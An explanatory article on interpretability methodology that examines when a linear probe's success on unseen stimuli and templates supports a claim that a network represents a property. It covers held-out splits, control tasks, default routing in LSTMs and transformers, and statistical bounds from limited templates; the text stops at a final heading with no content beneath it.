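# Checking a probe generalisation claim: unseen templates, single-stimulus patching and independent causal evidence

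## What a probe's success on new stimuli shows

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Training the probe does not change the network. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used probes to study whether networks encode properties such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether a statement is true, or whether a request is harmful. When a probe also works on items or wordings absent from its training data, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. This inference, the probe generalisation claim, is sometimes right, but several quite different processes inside the network could produce a good score on new items, and telling them apart takes further tests.

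### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation *h*, so a probing study starts by choosing a layer and a position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They took activations from layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. When they used the statement's last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

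Suppose the property is whether a noun names a living thing. The stimuli are nouns ("otter", "kettle") and the templates are fixed sentences with a gap for the noun. For each sentence the researcher stores *h* at the chosen position along with the correct label. The probe then computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* is a vector of weights as long as *h*, and *b* is a single number. A positive *s* counts as "living". Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, *w* · *h* measures how far the activation lies along it, and *b* sets the cut-off.

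There are two common ways to find *w*. Logistic regression turns *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method sets *w* to the average activation of the living nouns minus the average activation of the others, and usually chooses *b* to put the cut-off midway between the two averages. If another feature's direction overlaps with the property's, logistic regression tilts *w* to reduce the interference. This helps classification, but as Marks and Tegmark point out, *w* may then no longer lie along the property's direction. Two probes with the same accuracy can have different directions, which matters when an experiment intervenes along *w*.

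Accuracy is the share of test items on the correct side of the cut-off, so it depends on *b*. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen living noun scores higher than a randomly chosen non-living one, with ties counting half, so it does not depend on *b*. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. For example, if three living nouns score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-living nouns score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2, five of the six fall on the correct side of zero, for an accuracy of 0.83. Eight of the nine living/non-living pairs are in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. If a new template raises every score by 1.5, all six nouns are classified as living and accuracy drops to 0.50, while AUROC stays at 0.89. Anyone testing a probe on new wordings should ask for both numbers, since neither alone would show that the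 cut-off failed while the ordering stayed intact.

### What "held out" means

Studies report performance on "held-out" data, but the term covers very different tests.

| Held out | In the living-things study | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | A random fifth of the sentences | Nouns, templates, kinds of noun |
| Stimuli | Every sentence containing any of 40 chosen nouns | Templates, kinds of noun |
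| Templates | Every sentence in two of the five wordings | Nouns (unless the study holds those out too), kinds of noun |
| Categories | Every bird and every tool | Templates, and any correlate that runs across categories |

A random split of rows is the weakest of these splits. If 200 nouns each appear in five templates and a random fifth of the 1,000 sentences is set aside, only about 0.06 nouns are expected to occur solely in the test set, so almost every test noun also appears in the training data. Splitting by word is better, but variants of a word need to stay on the same side of the split, since a model's vocabulary may have separate entries for "otter", "Otter" and "otter" with a leading space. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed for word categories and found that 37% of its positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training data. Keeping the variants together lowered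 median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) from 0.874 to 0.841 in Pythia-160M, a small language model.

Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) came in pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. When a random row split put one text of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Splitting by pair gave 0.56. Averages can also hide the effect of leakage in individual cases. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed for running probability estimates about a random process, first on randomly chosen positions in a sequence and then on sequences new to the probe. The median R², the share of variance that the probe accounts for, fell only from 0.986 to 0.976. But for one slow-changing process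 in the model Qwen3.5-9B, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and to 0.64 when the test positions formed a contiguous block.

The drop is often larger when the test data come from a different source. Probes for harmful requests in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) averaged 0.90 on the ordinary test set and 0.65 out of distribution. A forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, went furthest in holding out whole datasets, training about 1,500 truth probes on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat and testing each probe on the other datasets. From the 13th layer on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that the best directly trained probe achieved on the target dataset. The post took this as evidence for a single generalised notion of truth in the model, which is the usual form of a probe generalisation claim. However, this measure should be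 reported alongside the score from guessing, because where the best direct probe reaches only 62.5% on a two-way question, guessing at 50% already recovers 80% of that accuracy.

### Three claims under one word

"The network represents the property" can mean three things. Decodability means some probe can predict the property from the activations. Sensitivity means an activation pattern varies with the property itself, across items and wordings, and not just with something that accompanied the property in the data. Such a pattern is a property-sensitive representation. Use means the network's output depends on that pattern.

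In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinctions, which they call weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. Their experiment shows how one can be present without another. They probed a robot-control model for task progress, the fraction of a task still remaining, and the probe reached an R² of 0.95. They then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" without changing the camera images. The probe's output hardly changed, although the robot was now making no progress on the task it had been given. A probe retrained with swapped instructions among the examples did respond, but its R² was only 0.33. This is some evidence of sensitivity, but a probe that detected any mismatch between noun and image would also have responded. When they added the original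 probe's direction to the activations, the robot's actions did not shift towards those of a later stage. They call this negative result narrow because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

A high held-out score is direct evidence that a variable can be decoded for items like those in the test set. The score still needs a baseline, because probes can also succeed on untrained networks. In simulations, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that once a random-weight network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the underlying variables as well as from a trained one. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model: probes could read certain remainders of an input number from a randomly initialised Pythia-160M well above chance. High scores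 are also easy to get in trained models. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), 89% of the candidate arithmetic concepts were decodable, mostly from heavily shared subspaces, so a high score was not evidence of structure specific to any one concept. A low score does not show that the information is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that a network encodes non-linearly.

How strongly success on new stimuli supports a claim of sensitivity depends on which correlations the train–test split breaks. A probe that tracks a correlate of the target property will still succeed if the correlation holds in the test set. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on how likely a text was, with no reference to truth. It classified Spanish–English translations as true or false accurately, because likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in that set, but it scored below chance on sets where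 the two are negatively correlated. Testing only on more new translations would never have exposed the problem. Their own truth probes survive this comparison, but Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

A held-out score gives no support to the claim of use, because the test never touches the network's output.

### Control tasks and selectivity

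A flexible probe might also do the work itself, by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher keeps the activations, draws a random label for each word in the vocabulary, gives every occurrence of the word that same label, and trains the same kind of probe on the result. This is the control task. Then

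selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising.

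The ceiling on control-task accuracy is the share of test items whose word occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. With two equally common labels and 80% of the test words familiar, the ceiling is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90. If the study holds out stimuli, no test word is familiar and every probe, however large, falls to about 0.50 on the control task. Selectivity is therefore useful with a row split, but with a split by stimulus it is just accuracy minus 0.50 and adds no information. A paper that cites selectivity and accuracy on held-out stimuli as separate support is counting the same evidence twice.

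Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a control task is a poor stand-in for a linguistic task because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

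A more basic limit on the probe generalisation claim is that a selective probe can still detect a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. Suppose the living nouns in the list are mostly common words and the others mostly rare. A probe that detects only word frequency will do well on the real labels and badly on the control labels, which were assigned at random without regard to frequency. Its selectivity will be high even though it has picked up nothing about living things.

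A control has to be designed for a particular correlate, and it leaves any others untested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would let the model recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat them by 0.284 AUROC on average in LLaMA 3.1 8B. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probed for the capabilities a query calls for, tested for reliance on surface vocabulary with 220 queries whose wording was misleading. Its probes identified the targeted property in 79.09% of them, compared with about 62% for classifiers that had only the text.

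### Decoding is not use

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how researchers came to distinguish what a probe can decode from what a network uses. He traces the method to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on static word embeddings, and observes that early work largely assumed a network uses whatever a probe finds. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so the property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. The intervention studies in the review had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its performance on sentences that test number agreement, which suggests that the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues found that removing the directions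 their probes had identified did not always cause a large loss in performance, even when the probing score was high.

In recent models too, a probe can succeed on an activation whether or not that activation has much effect on the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets and probed the activation at the line break for the upcoming rhyme word. In the largest model of each of three families, the probe did clearly better there than at later positions. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the effect was near zero, because these models were taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the probe could decode it at the line break.

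A model may also use only part of the information that a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many small features and removed some of those that a truth probe weights most heavily. Removing features that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped up to 27% of its true/false answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

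A paper might report that a probe classifies 40 unseen nouns as living or non-living with 95% accuracy, and conclude that the network represents whether something is alive. The score shows that a probe can decode the distinction for similar nouns in similar templates. The score would be the same if the network had a signal only for living things and treated every noun without that signal as non-living, which is called default routing. Experiments that can distinguish these explanations include testing new templates or invented words, activation patching (copying an activation from one run of the network into another) and erasure (removing directions until a new probe fails). Depending on the results, a reader should accept the claim, narrow it to something like "the network carries a signal for living things", or reject it.

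## How a default can produce the same success

In default routing, a network detects evidence for only one class and assigns everything else to the other. For example, a crude spam filter blocks messages that show signs of spam and delivers the rest, without checking them for signs that they are legitimate. It can still classify both spam and legitimate messages correctly in ordinary mail.

### An invented case

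In this invented example, a researcher trains a probe for "living thing" on a language model's activations for 200 animals and 200 tools. The probe correctly classifies 98 of 100 new animals and 98 of 100 new tools in the same templates. The researcher then tests it on other nouns. It classifies only 22 of 100 plants ("fern", "oak") as living, and 2 of 100 invented words such as "blicket", which give no evidence for either class.

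A simple model shows why the 98% score could not distinguish between two kinds of code. Suppose the network computes a single number for each noun, the signal, with some random noise. In a two-sided code, the signal averages +1 for living things and −1 for non-living ones. In a one-sided code, it averages 1 for living things and 0 for everything else. A difference-of-means probe puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 0 for the two-sided code and 0.5 for the one-sided code. If the noise is normally distributed, accuracy depends only on the distance from each class average to the cut-off, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. When that ratio is 2.05, the probe scores 98% on each class and has an AUROC of 0.998 with either code.

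The two-sided and one-sided codes give different results only for a noun with no evidence either way, such as an invented word, whose signal averages 0. In the two-sided code, 0 is the cut-off, so noise determines the label and about half the invented words come out as living. In the one-sided code, 0 is the average for tools, so about 98% come out as non-living. Testing more animals and tools would therefore not distinguish the codes, and neither would reporting accuracy for each class separately. Inspecting the activations would not distinguish them either, because the two clusters of points have a gap between them but no natural zero. If a researcher adds a constant to every activation, a change in the probe's *b* cancels it.

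A one-sided code for living things would still respond to ferns, so the low count for plants suggests a different problem. The signal seems to be for animals, or for something most animals share, such as moving about, and plants seem to be grouped with kettles because they lack it. The training data could not distinguish "living" from "animal", because every living noun in it was an animal.

None of this proves default routing. A probe has to return one of its two answers, so it must assign the invented words to a class, and its tendency to choose "non-living" may come from *b* rather than from anything the network does. The researcher still has to measure where uninformative stimuli fall relative to both classes and find out how the network processes them afterwards.

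### Number agreement in an LSTM

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a default of this kind in an LSTM (long short-term memory) language model, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Gates, sets of values between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory the network keeps and how much new material it adds. Each gate depends on the current word, the previous state and a bias term, a constant that the network learns in training and applies to every sentence.

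Their method, Generalised Contextual Decomposition, splits the network's state at each word into two parts: β, the contribution under study, and γ, everything else. The score for a candidate next word then splits in the same way:

*z* = *D*β + *D*γ + *c*

where *D* holds the output layer's weights and *c* is the output layer's own bias. The gates are non-linear, so their inputs do not simply add up. The method therefore gives each input its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could enter the sum, which is known as its Shapley value. By dropping *D*γ, the researchers could see which word would win on the strength of β alone.

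They applied this to number agreement. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", not the nearer noun "car". A prediction is correct when the right verb form scores higher than the wrong one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Subject and intervening noun | Example | Full model | Bias terms alone | Bias terms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | The boy near the car | 99.2 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
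| Singular, plural | The boy near the cars | 87.2 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | The boys near the car | 92.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The part of the prediction due to the bias terms alone favours the singular verb in at least 93% of sentences of every type, so its accuracy is nearly perfect for singular subjects and close to zero for plural ones. The full model is accurate on both because a plural subject provides enough evidence to override this default. The bias-only part is still computed with the sentence as input. The word vectors count towards γ, but the words also affect how the gates pass the bias contributions along, so the result can vary between sentence types.

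With the bias terms left out, accuracy on singular subjects falls to the 72.7% and 60.5% shown in the table. Both figures are above one half, so the singular nouns supply some evidence of their own. The output layer's bias also favours plural verbs on average, and without it these accuracies rise to 88.7% and 83.5%. The estimate of singular evidence depends heavily on how the calculation is done. An earlier version, which fixed the bias term's place in the order, gave 14.8% and 14.3% instead of the table's figures. The results for the bias terms alone barely changed, at 100%, 100%, 0% and 0.5%. The singular default is therefore well supported for this network, but the stronger claim that the network detects nothing about singular nouns is not.

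Pronouns gave a similar result. The researchers built sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", with 500 for each combination of male and female, and compared the scores for "he" and "she" as the next word. The full model favoured "he" in every sentence with two men and in only 1.2% of those with two women. But the bias terms and the output layer's bias, on their own, favoured "he" in every sentence, including those with two women. The full model's success with two men could therefore come from a default towards "he", even though its scores alone would suggest that it detects both genders.

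Weak evidence often failed to overcome this default. When two stereotypically female occupations replaced the explicitly female words in a sentence, the full model favoured "he" 84.6% of the time. Those occupations are gender-neutral, so "he" is not a mistake, but the result resembles the invented plant case. In both, the network defaults to one class when it does not pick up the evidence for the other strongly enough.

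The default can be the less common class in the training data. For pronouns, the default was masculine, and "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she". For agreement, the default was singular, even though the plural forms of the verbs in the test occurred more than five times as often as the singular forms. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the default class probably depends on the phenomenon. A researcher therefore has to measure which class is the default and cannot infer it from frequency.

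A network can also store the two classes in different places. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) traced how an English language model developed gender information during training. Female words drove the development of the most important gender unit, while male words dominated the gender information spread across the other dimensions. A study of only that unit would find a one-sided code, even though the network carries information about both classes.

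### Defaults in transformers

A result about an LSTM's gates may not carry over to current language models. Almost all of them are transformers, which have no memory gates and use attention to move information between words.

In the closest later test, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in three transformers, Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, each normally zero or positive. At the input layer, nearly all the features that affected the choice of verb were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Only one feature had the opposite pattern, in Llama on one of three sets of sentences.

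The researchers then ran a swap test on each feature. They took two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, gave the feature in one sentence the value it had in the other, and measured how much of the difference in verb preference this accounted for. In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", removing Pythia's strongest plural feature moved the preference 64% of the way to singular, while adding it to the singular sentence moved the preference only 21% of the way to plural. The figures for Gemma's main feature were 56% and 26%. This is what we would expect if these two models default to singular, since removing the evidence for plural should then be enough to produce a singular verb. In Llama, though, the figures were 46% and 69%, and adding the feature had the larger effect in all three sets of sentences.

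The scarcity of singular features is weaker evidence for a singular default than it looks. A sparse autoencoder discourages negative values, so it can describe a two-valued property with one feature and a constant offset, which looks one-sided even if the network treats the two values alike. Other parts of Pythia also had features that were high for singular subjects. A singular default is reasonably well supported in Pythia and Gemma but less certain in Llama.

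Translation models have a masculine default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested models on sentences that gave no cue to a person's gender but required a gendered form in translation. Llama2 and TowerBase, both transformers, used the masculine about 85% of the time, and TowerInstruct, which had further training on instructions, used it about 75% of the time. Translation models can keep to this default even when there is a cue. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports that they often used a masculine form for a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence referred to the person as "she". They did not have the same problem with male cues and stereotypically female professions.

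A model can default to one answer even when its activations contain evidence for another. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but several still answered "male" for some or most of these occupations when they had to choose. A probe on those activations could correctly find a female signal even though the output defaults to male. Neither the output nor a probe is therefore enough on its own to establish default routing.

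### A default that has its own features

So far the default class has had little or no signal of its own. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a default that does have features. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, traced which features influenced which others, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing feature values in the original model.

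The model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and the model replied that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. They received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

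The results of the interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal values, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents successful cases.

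On Anthropic's account, the "unknown name" features in this model are active whenever a name appears, unless the model recognises it. A researcher who trains a probe to separate familiar from unfamiliar names may well find a direction that is strongly active for unfamiliar names, and could take that as evidence that the model detects unfamiliarity. But a strong signal for a class can be part of the default, so the researcher has to find out what switches the signal on and off.

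This default also depends on context. When the same model was given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, rather than as a question to the assistant, it continued with "Pickleball". The default can also fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model decline to answer.

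Other models seem to have the opposite default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how small open models respond to questions they cannot answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a refusal direction to the activation made most confident wrong answers begin as refusals, although only about a third of these became full refusals. Subtracting it turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei found no concentrated feature for making up an answer and concludes that attempting an answer is the default. Not finding a feature in one sparse dictionary is weak evidence that none exists, but the subtraction result also suggests that answering is the default. All 147 refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended, so the signal may respond to recent dates more than to missing knowledge.

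Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that affect whether a model answers or declines, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining acted later and often failed to reverse the earlier effect. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Since there are components for both choices, neither looks like a pure default. A researcher cannot assume that Anthropic's result for Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for another model, or even that the other model's default will be the same.

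### Judging the claim class by class

A network can be sensitive to one class and default to the other. Saying that a network represents grammatical number therefore makes two claims, that it detects plural subjects and that it detects singular ones. The evidence that the LSTM detects plural subjects is strong, but the evidence that it detects singular ones is mixed. An average over both classes hides this difference, so *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) adds a measure for transformers that compares the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verbs separately for singular and plural subjects.

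An absent signal can still be informative. If every subject is either singular or plural and the network detects every plural, the absence of a plural signal identifies singular subjects perfectly. Written English does something similar with most nouns, marking the plural with an ending and the singular with nothing. A network that works this way does distinguish singular from plural, which is a good reason not to treat a default as an error. But the signal can also be absent for other reasons, such as weak evidence or a word that is new to the network, and the default class then includes items that do not belong there.

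How much a one-sided code matters depends on the property. Messages that do not mention a weapon have nothing in common for a network to detect, so a signal for "mentions a weapon" may be all there is to find, and a fair test only has to check whether that signal holds across items and wordings. Truth is different, because a network that recognises some statements as true and treats all others as false cannot separate a falsehood from a claim it has no information about. Using a truth probe to catch false statements therefore requires evidence that the network detects falsehood as well. "Living" is closer to the weapon case, since non-living things such as pebbles and sonnets share little beyond not being alive. The claim that a network carries a signal for living things can be correct even if the network has no signal for non-living ones.

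The living-things study could turn out in several ways, depending on what evidence the network detects. In the table, plants are the unfamiliar living things, and pebbles and clouds are the unfamiliar non-living things.

| Evidence the network detects | New animals and new tools | Plants | Pebbles and clouds | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living and non-living | Correct | Living | Non-living | Scores between the two classes |
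| Living only, default non-living | Correct | Living | Non-living | Non-living, with scores like those of tools |
| Non-living only, default living | Correct | Living | Non-living | Living, with scores like those of animals |
| Animals only, default non-living | Correct | Non-living | Non-living | Non-living, with scores like those of tools |
| Tools only, default living | Correct | Living | Living | Living, with scores like those of animals |
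| Animals and tools, but no broader property | Correct | Scores between the two classes | Scores between the two classes | Scores between the two classes |

The column for new animals and new tools is the ordinary held-out test, and every account predicts success on it. No other column is enough by itself to tell the accounts apart. Plants classified as living would also fit a network that detects only tools, and invented words that score like tools would fit either a signal for living things or a signal for animals. Real results will be less clear, because a network may respond weakly to some plants and an invented word can resemble a real one. The accounts also differ in their predictions about patching. Under a non-living default, copying an invented word's activation into a sentence about an animal should work about as well as copying a tool's.

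The invented results best fit "animals only, default non-living". The 22 plants that the probe classified as living could reflect a weak signal that extends beyond animals, and the researcher has not yet tried pebbles or clouds. So far, the results support the claim that the probe can separate animals from tools and that this does not extend to most plants, but not the broader claim that the network represents whether something is alive.

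## Testing the probe on unseen templates

So far, the researcher in the living-things study has tested the probe on new nouns only in the sentence templates used for training. An activation carries information about the sentence as well as the noun, so the probe's direction may work only in templates like those. To check, the researcher applies the same probe, without retraining it, to nouns in templates it wasn't trained on.

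### Writing the templates

The new templates should differ from the training templates in ways that could plausibly affect the activations, especially in syntax, length, noun position and expected answer format.

| What varies | One template | Another template |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | She drew the otter. | It was the otter that she drew. |
| Length | Here is the otter. | After a long search through the museum's catalogue, she found a drawing of the otter. |
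| Position of the noun | The otter was in the second photograph. | In the second photograph was the otter. |
| Answer format | Is an otter a living thing? Answer yes or no. | An otter is (A) a non-living thing (B) a living thing. Answer with a letter. |

Every template has to suit both classes. "The kettle was hungry" is odd in a way that "The otter was hungry" is not, so a probe could separate the classes by detecting the oddness.

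A researcher can also easily write templates that differ in wording but give the same activations. In most language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the researcher takes the activation at the noun, "The otter was in the second photograph" and "The otter cost nine pounds" give the same vector, so the two templates count as one. Taking the activation at the end of the sentence avoids this.

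If every training template asks "Is this a living thing?", the activation at the end of the prompt may reflect the answer the model is about to give, such as "yes", rather than the property. Asking "Is this a non-living thing?" reverses the answer but leaves the property unchanged. Swapping options A and B does the same. A probe that tracks the answer will then rank the nouns backwards.

The templates in *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) are a useful example, although the study did not use a probe. The researchers trained language models on facts about invented entities and measured how far the models extended those facts to related entities. They wrote the training facts in 30 sentence templates, and 10 of the 12 evaluation templates were new. They plotted the result for each template separately, so a poor result on one template would be visible. However, the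 evaluation templates belonged to the same three grammatical groups as the training ones: present tense, past tense, and constructions such as "tends to". The design therefore tests new phrases within familiar constructions, and supporting a claim about new syntax would require holding out a whole group.

### Crossing, holding out and freezing

The researcher puts every noun into every template, then holds out some of both. With 240 nouns and 16 templates, for example, the researcher could train the probe on 140 nouns in six templates, use two more templates to choose the layer and other settings, and keep the remaining 100 nouns and eight templates for the final test. This gives four blocks of results.

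| | Six training templates | Eight new templates |
|---|---|---|
| 140 training nouns | Training data | New wording only |
| 100 new nouns | New nouns only | New nouns in new wording |

The claim depends on the result in the bottom right block. If that result is poor, the other blocks help explain why. For example, a probe that has learned something specific to "otter" may recognise the word in any sentence, so it can do well on training nouns in new templates but badly on new nouns.

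Before looking at any results from the eight test templates, the researcher has to fix the direction *w*, the cut-off *b*, the layer, the token position, any rescaling of the activations and the pass mark. The pass mark could be, for example, an AUROC of at least 0.90 and an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every template.

If the probe averages activations over several tokens, the researcher also has to fix which tokens before seeing the test results. For a probe that detects deception in a model's replies, an average over the whole reply reflects its length, its layout and any reasoning before the answer, while an average over the last few tokens gives more weight to how the reply ends. Rewriting the same replies in a fixed sentence can raise the AUROC under one averaging rule and lower it under the other, so choosing the rule after seeing the results can determine whether the probe appears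 to generalise.

### Templates are the unit of evidence

A paper that tests a probe on eight unseen templates with 100 nouns each could truthfully report accuracy on 800 unseen sentences. But it would have only eight independent observations of the effect of wording, because a template that disturbs the activations is likely to disturb them for all 100 nouns.

Suppose the probe passes in all eight. Let *p* be the share of templates, out of the whole range that the claim covers, in which it would fail. The probability that *n* randomly drawn templates include no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 10%, eight templates would all pass 43% of the time, so a clean result would be no surprise. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result has a probability of only 5%:

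(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Templates tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A probe that passes on all eight wordings tested could still fail on almost a third of wordings. With one failure in eight, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 47%. Using the 800 rows as the sample size, instead of the eight wordings, would give a bound of 0.4% for a probe with no failures, which is far too optimistic.

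The formula assumes that the researcher drew the templates independently and at random from the range claimed. Templates that one person writes quickly rarely meet this condition. If eight templates are four pairs of near-paraphrases, they are closer to four independent templates than to eight, and the bound for four is 53%. If all the templates are short statements, the bound does not apply to questions, no matter how many templates pass. It is better to collect a long list of sentence frames, for example from a corpus of ordinary text, and draw the test templates from it at random. The claim then covers frames like those on the list.

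The same problem affects error bars on the average score. If the errors for two nouns in the same template have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* rows with *m* nouns per template carry about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent rows. With a correlation of 0.1, the 800 rows are equivalent to about 73 independent ones. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole templates and whole nouns, though it will still be rough with only eight templates.

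### One direction or a new probe for each template

A paper may report that probing works in every template after training a separate probe on each one. This shows that probes can decode the property in each template, but not that a single direction carries it in all of them. A claim about a general representation needs evidence of that shared direction.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, ran both tests and got very different results. They gave language models short causal stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and trained probes to predict the answer that the story supports. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they wrote 80 of these questions in five ways. They trained a separate probe on each version, and its accuracy on held-out questions from the same version was between 0.963 and 1.000. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to the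 other four versions.

| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Chinese | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.688 | 0.781 |
| Short | 0.838 | – | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | – | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | – | 0.569 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.450 | – |

The average is 0.672. Every version used the same 80 questions, so the drop comes from the wording, not from unfamiliar questions. Ding and Zhang conclude that the direction they recovered depends on the template.

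That may be right, but these accuracies cannot establish it, because a shifted cut-off would also lower them. Four of the results are exactly 0.500, which is what a probe scores if it gives every question the same label and the two labels are equally common. The results also depend on which version the probe was trained on. The probe trained on the original version reached 0.838 on passive questions, while the probe trained on the passive version scored 0.500 on the original ones. The AUROC for each training and test pair would show whether the probe still ranked the questions correctly.

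The choice of layer may also matter. Ding and Zhang compared the five templates at layer 16. In another experiment, they trained a probe on ordinary commonsense questions and tested it on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions about made-up entities. Accuracy on CounterBench's two parts was 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16, but 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24. Yet layer 16 had the highest accuracy on the original questions, 0.994. Choosing a layer by its score on familiar material can therefore lead to poor transfer. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Setting aside two templates for choosing the layer avoids both problems.

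### Finding out why a template failed

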